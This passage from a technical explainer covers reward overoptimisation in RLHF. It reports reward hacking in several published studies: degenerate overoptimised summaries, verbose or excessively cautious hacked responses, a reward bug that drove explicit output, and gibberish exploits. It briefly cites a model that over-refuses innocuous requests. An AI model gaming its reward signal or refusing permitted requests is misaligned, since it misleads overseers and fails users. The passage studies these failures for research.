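Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors, and how often they preferred the policy's version served as the measure of quality. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted preference rate, so the experiment could compare predicted and actual preference at each distance from the reference policy.

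With light optimisation, the summaries improved. With more, people's preference for them fell behind the reward model's prediction, then declined while the prediction kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same work, adds that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. This fits extremal Goodhart well, since quality peaked at a score that few human-written summaries exceed.

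The post illustrates the decline with a 28-year-old man in San Jose who asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. A normally trained model summarised him as wanting to get into gymnastics for the first time and asking whether it was too late. The overoptimised model's summary begins: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then claims that this is harming his long-term fitness and ends with a profane demand for a change of "policy". The man had said nothing about logistics and had not postponed anything.

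Stiennon and colleagues published eight summaries from the overoptimised policy, and they are very similar even though the posts cover subjects as different as a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend. All eight contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, the same insult and the word "pls". Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and six refer to an attempted compromise that the human summary of the post doesn't mention. Stiennon and colleagues described the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but said they still reflected the rough gist of the posts.

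Text like this is extremely improbable under the reference policy. A divergence of 250 nats over at most 48 tokens is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token is around 180 times more probable under the policy than under the reference. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about $10^{109}$ draws per prompt to reach the same divergence.

Such failures would have been hard to predict from ordinary tests. Stiennon and colleagues tested their later, larger reward model on pairs in which one summary had the participants' roles reversed, and it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, while other people preferred it 84% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 63% for the model and 76% for people. The RL policies converged on the longest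 summaries allowed. These tests used a different reward model from the overoptimisation experiment, so the comparison is indirect, but they suggest that a reward model can detect reversed roles and still have a bias that a policy can exploit extensively.

The effect also occurs without a neural reward model or RL. The same paper scored summaries with ROUGE, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 samples. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

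ROUGE also became less informative on better summaries. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, or chance, when both summaries came from the RL policy. That policy was not trained on ROUGE, so the change in the kind of text was enough to remove the correlation. Part of the drop may reflect harder comparisons, since people also disagree more about two summaries from one RL policy. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

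### Hacked responses that read well

More recent examples are harder to spot. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the hacked responses are well formed but less relevant to the prompt, and they follow patterns that the reward model scores highly, such as redundancy or excessive caution. The runs used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Mistral, on dialogue and summarisation tasks.

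In tests by Miao and colleagues, plain PPO seems to have left Llama 3 no better at dialogue than it was before RL, and perhaps slightly worse. They used GPT-4 to compare several versions of the model with a common opponent, a model trained with their own method for preventing reward hacking. On questions about helpfulness, the opponent beat the supervised model 72% of the time and the plain PPO model 76% of the time. The other two dialogue tests showed the same pattern. PPO did help on summarisation, where it cut the opponent's wins from 81% to 66%. A language model's verdicts are only a proxy, though Miao and colleagues also ran checks with a second language model and with people.

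Errors in a reward signal can lead a deployed model to overuse a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main source was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than responses to the same problems that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

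The habit also spread to responses where the signal did not apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, since developers reuse text from earlier models. OpenAI does not say in the post whether the signal was learned from human comparisons, or whether training included a KL penalty. But the case shows the same selection, since a reward for playfulness also favoured an irrelevant word and training made that word more common.

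A mention of a goblin in one answer is harmless, and OpenAI noticed the pattern only across many conversations. The pattern would also incur only a small KL penalty. If training raises the share of answers containing a word from one in a thousand to one in ten and changes nothing else, the divergence is only 0.37 nats. If the reference policy has already learned the habit from its fine-tuning data, keeping it adds nothing to the penalty.

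## How the KL penalty changes the policy and keeps responses coherent

A short formula gives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective. We can use it to calculate how much extra proxy reward a response needs before it becomes common, and to see why gibberish needs far more than an ordinary sentence. It also helps explain an accident in which the penalty kept the text fluent while the reward made its content as bad as possible.

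### The best policy for a given β

Consider a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation for now. The objective is a sum over possible responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

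This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator do not sum to one. Call their sum $Z$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Substituting $Z\pi^*$ for the denominator gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. Training can therefore raise the objective only by bringing the policy closer to $\pi^*$, and the divergence is zero only when the two agree. With the prompt restored, the best policy is

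$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

If two responses have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. A difference in score multiplies that ratio by a factor, and a smaller $\beta$ moves that factor further from 1.

In practice, training only approaches this policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close it gets, using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They drew many continuations from the reference and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the reward of the best policy at each divergence. After two million training samples, PPO fell well short of that reward, though longer training closed most of the gap. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and since the objective has only one optimum, some of those runs cannot have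 reached it.

### The price of an unlikely response

Dividing the formula for one response, $a$, by the formula for another, $b$, removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose $b$ is $k$ nats more probable than $a$ under the reference, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $k$. Then $a$ becomes the more probable of the two only if

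$$r(a)-r(b)>\beta k.$$

So $\beta$ is a price, in units of proxy reward per nat.

An example with three possible responses shows how the price works when the reward model makes a serious mistake.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gibberish exploit | 0.000001 | 10 | −5 |

(The probabilities sum to slightly more than 1, which dividing by $Z$ corrects.)

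At $\beta=1$, the three weights are $0.9e^{1}=2.446$, $0.1e^{2}=0.739$ and $0.000001e^{10}=0.022$. They sum to 3.207, so the best policy gives the ordinary answer 76.3% of the time, the better answer 23.0% and the exploit 0.7%. Its expected true reward is 1.19. The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

| β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
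|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.008% | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 1.1 | 78.1% | 21.5% | 0.3% | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 0.7 | 52.9% | 24.5% | 22.5% | 3.27 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 9.79 | −4.84 |

True reward improves at first because the better answer starts with a probability of 10%, while the exploit has to become 3,000 times more probable to reach even 0.3%. True reward later collapses abruptly because $\beta$ is in an exponent, so halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the exploit's multiplier from about 22,000 to about 485 million.

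A response overtakes the ordinary answer when its extra reward exceeds $\beta$ times the number of nats by which it is less probable under the reference. The exploit scores 9 points more than the ordinary answer and is 13.7 nats less probable, so it overtakes once $\beta$ falls below 0.66. The better answer is only 2.2 nats less probable, but it scores only 1 point more, so it doesn't overtake until $\beta$ falls below 0.46, when the exploit already has almost all of the probability. No value of $\beta$ makes the better answer the most common one, because the penalty applies the same $\beta$ to every departure from the reference, whether it is an improvement or a mistake by the reward model.

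### Why gibberish is expensive

The reference writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Each token that is unlikely after the preceding text therefore adds to the price.

Suppose a typical token of ordinary text has a probability of 1 in 5, and a typical token of gibberish 1 in 10,000. The difference is 7.6 nats per token, or 182 nats over a 24-token story continuation of the kind Ziegler and colleagues used. At $\beta=0.1$, a gibberish continuation would need 18.2 more points of proxy reward to become more probable than one particular ordinary continuation.

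The gibberish would need a still larger reward lead to dominate the policy, because it competes with all the ordinary continuations together. Their combined probability under the reference is close to 1, while the gibberish's is $e^{-221}$. If the ordinary continuations all score about the same, the gibberish must score about 22 points higher to make up half of the policy's output. With the reward scaled as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, that lead is about 22 standard deviations of the scores given to the reference's samples.

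A single odd word in a normal sentence incurs a much smaller penalty, at 7.6 nats or 0.76 points. The penalty for each repeated word also shrinks as the repetition continues, because a language model often gives another repeat a high probability once a word has appeared several times in a row.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using only the sentiment classifier's score as the reward. The policy's average score reached about 8, which corresponds to a classifier probability of 99.97% for positive sentiment. The six samples they published, two for each of three story openings, are all the same string, which includes the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

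That run had lost variety as well as coherence, so they also tried rewarding variety directly. The penalty already contains such a reward, as splitting the logarithm shows:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its responses vary more. The second term rewards text that is probable under the reference. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the whole penalty with an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. The policy again scored about 8, and its output was still gibberish, though the words varied somewhat. Coherence must therefore come mainly from the second term.

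### What the direction of the divergence allows

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the best policy, however high the score. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no response is strictly impossible. But a response with probability $e^{-221}$ under the reference model remains very unlikely after multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$, unless the score $r$ is enormous or $\beta$ is very small.

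Dropping responses increases the divergence much less than adding gibberish does. If a policy drops some of the reference's responses and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of the reference's output that it keeps. Dropping a tenth of the output gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, and dropping 99% gives 4.6. Devoting half of the policy's output to the 24-token gibberish above would give about 110 nats.

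These penalties would be very different if they used the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's responses. The penalty would be infinite if the policy gave zero probability to any response the reference can produce. A policy that wrote gibberish half the time and otherwise copied the reference would have a penalty of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the average would include almost no gibberish.

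Pretraining uses this other direction, with human text in place of the reference. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the contrast to explain why pretrained models write varied text, including text no human would write, while models trained with RLHF often settle on a narrow range of responses (mode collapse). One of their examples is a model that learns to avoid harm by refusing even innocuous requests.

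The exact optimum preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores, so it would not narrow among them in this way. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat mode collapse as a sign that real training departs from the optimum. But some narrowing would occur even at the optimum, because a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in score. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of half a point multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival by 148.

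### Fluent text of the worst kind

A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed that a model can stay coherent while being trained to produce bad content. The bug, introduced by a code change, flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. They note that flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model was trained toward negative sentiment but stayed close to natural language.

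It may seem odd that reversing the penalty preserved its effect. The likely explanation is that the first flip reversed the whole training signal, penalty included, and the second flip cancelled the first for the penalty alone. The algorithm would then have maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[-r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy for this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$, which favours text that is fluent and has the lowest possible score.

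The labellers' instructions determined what the model wrote. They were to choose the happiest continuation of a story, but to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

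The penalty could not have prevented this, because the reversed reward was wrong everywhere, including on text the reference might well write. Ziegler and colleagues' main sentiment experiments allowed 10 nats of divergence, which is enough for a policy to write nothing but one kind of text if that kind makes up at least one in 22,000 of the reference's responses. Their reference had been fine-tuned on novels, so explicit passages may well have been that common after many openings. The penalty could still keep the sentences grammatical.

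### The reference as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ represents the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior.

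When the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would accept the response, and $\beta=1$, the best policy is exactly the distribution we would get by sampling from the reference, showing each response to the reader and throwing away the rejected ones. Suppose the reference gives a plain answer 90% of the time, which readers accept 20% of the time, and a better answer 10% of the time, which they accept 80% of the time. Of the accepted responses, 69% are plain and 31% are better.

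At $\beta=0.5$ the formula squares the acceptance probabilities, as if two independent readers both had to approve each response. The better answer then makes up 64% of the accepted responses. At $\beta=0.1$ effectively ten readers have to approve, and the better answer makes up more than 99.9%. With no penalty the number of readers is infinite, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as treating the observation as "absolute truth".

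A small $\beta$ is dangerous when the reward model is wrong because the ten readers are one reward model counted ten times. Its bias compounds with each repetition, whereas ten independent readers would have different biases.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest building the reward from the logarithm of an estimated probability, or at least bounding the reward, to limit how far the evidence can move the policy. In the three-response example, capping the proxy reward at 2 would cut the exploit's share at $\beta=0.5$ from 98% to about one in 220,000 and raise expected true reward from −4.84 to 1.45. They also note that it can be hard to know what the policy has been conditioned on. A reward for images that people find beautiful might lead a model to depict a more beautiful world, or to imitate someone seeking the rater's approval.

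### Collapse under a perfect reward

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a separate problem from errors in the reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they would not want a language model to produce only the best response. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation. Those experiments used imperfect rewards, so they cannot show how much collapse a perfect reward would cause.

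The claim is easiest to accept for open-ended writing. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, but a reward that scores each response separately cannot penalize repetition across responses. The claim is less obvious for a translation or a factual question, where one excellent answer might be enough.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this objection and give two replies. The first is that a full distribution over answers shows how uncertain the model is, and in larger models these uncertainty estimates are often well calibrated. The second is that a model's single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it. The first reply is a good reason to preserve the distribution, but the second is weaker here because the most probable output under a model need not be the one with the highest true reward.

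They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it brings the policy close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates. Generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RL with the penalty. But the target distribution in these methods also reflects the preferences that developers want to impose, so the comparison shows that reinforcement learning is one of several ways to reach such a target and is weaker evidence of how much the reward contributes. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which can also handle targets that RLHF cannot.

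This view usefully separates choosing a target from reaching it, and Korbak and colleagues point out that each step can fail independently. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, the target is bad because it puts 98% of its probability on gibberish. A training run that missed this target could have a higher true reward than one that reached it. The exploit would appear only about once in a million samples from the reference, so a run might never find it unless a series of smaller errors led the policy there.

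Because the two steps are separate, developers can also try to sample from the best policy without training one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents whose weights are not available to outsiders. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel with the unchanged model. A smaller trained model predicts how much reward each attempt will go on to earn, and the method repeatedly drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. With perfect predictions and enough attempts, the results would follow the same formula as the optimum of penalised RL.

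The method outperformed prompting alone on simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. With enough computation, it also outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs access to the model's weights. Hwang and colleagues note that in practice one can keep the best attempt, as best-of-$n$ does. High task scores therefore show that the approach is useful, but not that it samples accurately from the optimum.

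The Bayesian account also has gaps. Korbak and colleagues say that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$, and that it does not yet explain why Bai and colleagues found reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does give this relationship in one simple case. If the reference's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy gains $\sigma^2/\beta$ in average score at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so

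$$\text{gain}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

However, this compares the best policies for different values of $\beta$. It would explain the pattern within a single run only if the policy stayed close to this sequence of best policies as it trained.

### Part of the goal, or insurance against error

Developers can use the KL penalty to defend against reward hacking, giving up some proxy reward to keep the policy on text where they can trust the scores. Korbak and colleagues, who make a Bayesian argument for the penalty, see it as part of the goal, which is to adjust the reference model's distribution rather than replace it with the single best response. The two views are compatible, and Ziegler and colleagues gave both kinds of reason when they introduced the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues add to the Bayesian argument that a reward may make sense only up to a point.

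The insurance and Bayesian readings lead to different decisions when the reward model improves. Suppose someone corrects the exploit's proxy reward in the three-response example from 10 to −5, so that every score is right. At $\beta=1$, the best policy still gives the better answer only 23% of the time, for an expected true reward of 1.23. With no penalty, it would always give the better answer and earn 2. If the penalty is insurance against errors in the reward model, the 0.77 of lost reward no longer protects against anything, and developers should lower $\beta$. On the Bayesian reading, they should lower it only if they want to give the reward more weight relative to the reference policy.

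The insurance and Bayesian views of the KL penalty also differ on which model should serve as the reference when the reward model is updated during training. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons of the policy's own responses during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. The range of text it could score reliably should therefore have moved with the policy, while the reference stayed fixed. If the penalty is insurance against the reward model's errors, it would make sense to move the reference too, towards the responses that people had judged most recently. A Bayesian would keep the original reference, because new evidence about people's preferences changes the posterior but not the prior.

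## Why the best policy is a compromise: how true reward rises and then falls

Developers must decide how far the policy may move from the reference, whether they treat the KL penalty as insurance or as part of the goal. The largest divergence they allow is the *KL budget*, written $K$. True reward usually peaks at an intermediate budget. A short inequality bounds how much true reward can rise or fall under any budget.

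### How far a budget can move an average

Let $f$ be any number attached to a response, such as its score, its length or its true reward, and let $\mu$ be the average of $f$ under the reference policy. How far another policy can shift that average depends on how often the reference produces extreme values of $f$. Call $f$ *sub-Gaussian* with scale $\sigma$ if, for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{t(f-\mu)}\big]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

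A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this condition with equality, so the condition roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under that distribution. Any quantity confined to a fixed range also qualifies.

The rest follows from the formula for the best policy. At $\beta=1$, with a function $g$ in place of the reward, the penalised objective equals $\log Z$ minus a KL divergence, which is never negative. So for every policy,

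$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g}\big].$$

Set $g=t(f-\mu)$ for some positive $t$, and suppose that the policy stays within $K$ nats. Then

$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mu\big)\le K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ leaves $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ on the right. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same argument with $-f$ in place of $f$ limits how far the average can fall, so

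$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]\big|\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Half a nat therefore allows a shift of at most one $\sigma$, 2 nats allow two, 8 allow four and 32 allow eight, so doubling the maximum shift takes four times the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that no training algorithm can exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on how $f$ is distributed under the reference.

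When scores are normally distributed, the best policy can reach the limit exactly, as the previous section showed, and best-of-$n$ sampling comes close. The best of 1,000 normal draws gains 3.24 standard deviations on average, and the limit at its divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula used to calculate that divergence gives only an upper bound. The true divergence can be much lower when the reference policy often repeats answers. If it always gives the same answer to a prompt, all $n$ draws are identical and the divergence is zero.

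The same square root appeared earlier in statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studied an analyst who tries many analyses on one noisy dataset and reports the most striking result. On average, the reported result overstates the truth by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the noise and the choice of what to report. Choosing the analysis in advance makes $I=0$, so there is no bias. If the analyst instead picks the largest of $m$ independent estimates, $I=\log m$, and if none of the effects is real, the overstatement approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ as $m$ grows. Picking the response with the highest proxy reward inflates its score in the same way.

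### What a small budget caps

The proxy reward is $r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e$ is the reward model's error. If $e$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma_e$, a policy within $K$ nats of the reference policy can raise the average error by at most $\sigma_e\sqrt{2K}$. If $r^*$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma_*$, the policy can change the average true reward by at most $\sigma_*\sqrt{2K}$ in either direction.

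For example, let $\sigma_*=1$, $\sigma_e=0.5$ and $K=2$. True reward can change by at most 2 in either direction, and the gain in proxy reward can overstate the gain in true reward by at most 1. If training raised the proxy reward by 1.8, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.8. Cutting the budget from 2 nats to 0.5 would halve both the largest possible harm and the largest possible gain.

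Developers cannot use this as a safety certificate, because they do not know $\sigma_*$ or $\sigma_e$. The sub-Gaussian condition may also fail. Mroueh notes that most reward models end in a layer with unbounded output, so nothing in their design confines the scores to a range. For somewhat heavier tails, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the limit becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK,$$

where $c$ is larger the heavier the tail. At large budgets the second term dominates, and the possible shift grows in proportion to $K$ itself.

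That extra term matters because the sub-Gaussian limits alone do not imply a peak in true reward. They allow the gain and the harm to grow at the same rate, as $\sqrt{K}$. True reward rises and then falls if the harm starts smaller than the gain but grows faster.

### Why the curve turns down

The earlier case of answers with too many examples has this property. An answer with $t$ examples has true reward $t-0.05t^2$, which peaks at $t=10$, while the reward model has learned the straight line $0.9t$. Suppose that under the reference $t$ is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. (This allows negative values of $t$, which real answers cannot have, but it keeps the algebra short.) The best policy for a budget of $K$ nats then shifts the mean of $t$ to $2+2\sqrt{2K}$ and leaves the spread unchanged.

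| KL budget (nats) | Average number of examples | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 14 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 18 | 14.4 | 0 |

With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the gain in true reward is $d(2.26-0.4d) = 2.26\sqrt{K} - 0.4K$. The first term comes from the useful examples and the second from the tedious ones. The second can grow in proportion to $K$ because true reward here has a ceiling of 5 but no floor, so its lower tail is heavier than a normal distribution's.

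The best KL budget is 8 nats, even though the proxy reward overstates the gain by 4 there. A developer who required the proxy to be accurate would stop much earlier and get less true reward.

Mroueh derives a general limit on true reward with a similar shape, a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence. The derivation assumes that the reward model overestimates more as policies move away from the reference. It therefore shows that growing overestimation can explain a fall in true reward, but experiments are needed to determine whether real reward models overestimate in this way.

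### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Stiennon and colleagues had traced such a curve for summaries with human judges, but collecting enough human judgments to fit a formula would be expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a *gold reward model*, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They defined its score as the true reward, which they could then compute for any response.

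A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the response with the higher gold score was always marked as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. Gao and colleagues then optimised the policy against each proxy, with either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Except in one experiment on the penalty itself, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so each run covered a wide range of divergences.

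In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and change with the reward model and its data. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast true reward climbs at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

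True reward peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-$n$, this means $a-2bd=0$, so $d=a/(2b)$. For RL, it means $a-b\log d-b=0$, so $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Substituting these values of $d$ into the reward formulas gives the heights of the peaks.

| | Best-of-$n$ | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
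| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| Nats at that distance, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

The RL peak is very sensitive to the ratio $a/b$, which appears in an exponent. With made-up coefficients $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 after 20 nats. Reducing $b$ by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to 41 nats and raises it to 2.2. A KL budget that suits one reward model could therefore be far too small or too large for a slightly different one.

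Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula's slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches 0. This is impossible for a sub-Gaussian gold score, because the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ limit caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ per unit of $d$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails there, but the finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

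Gao and colleagues found no good formula for the proxy scores, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$ but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them. They still use that rough line to interpret the coefficients, attributing the gap between its slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart, since independent noise only lowers the slope, and most of $b$ to extremal Goodhart.

RL needed many more nats of KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. At first, RL had a lower gold score for the same proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher.

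### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust. With the policy and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward model size. By the formulas above, a smaller $b$ with the same $a$ makes true reward peak higher and at a larger KL divergence, so a better reward model justifies a larger KL budget.

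More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score after optimisation as training for one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this holds up, developers could use held-out loss to estimate a reward model's robustness before they train a policy.

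Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner. The study tested only these two sizes, both small by current standards.

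### A gold model is not a person

One question from the experiment shows how optimisation affects individual answers and how the gold model can mis-score them. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the policy first gave a muddled reply about mussels and clams. The best of 10 samples, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score below the starting policy's average. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48, though most people who know the riddle would prefer the sponge.

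The curves therefore measure only the difference between a small reward model and a large one. If both overrate long or flattering answers, a policy that exploits this will also raise the gold score and look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and add that correlations between reward models may keep the results from carrying over to real settings. The gold model's labels were also more consistent than human ones. The human judgments collected by Stiennon and colleagues support the general shape of the curves, but they do not confirm the formulas or the number of nats at which true reward peaks.

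### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model. They treat $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a response's score and adjust the policy until these scores fit people's comparisons. Skipping the reward model may not prevent overoptimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs that allowed a large KL divergence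 often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

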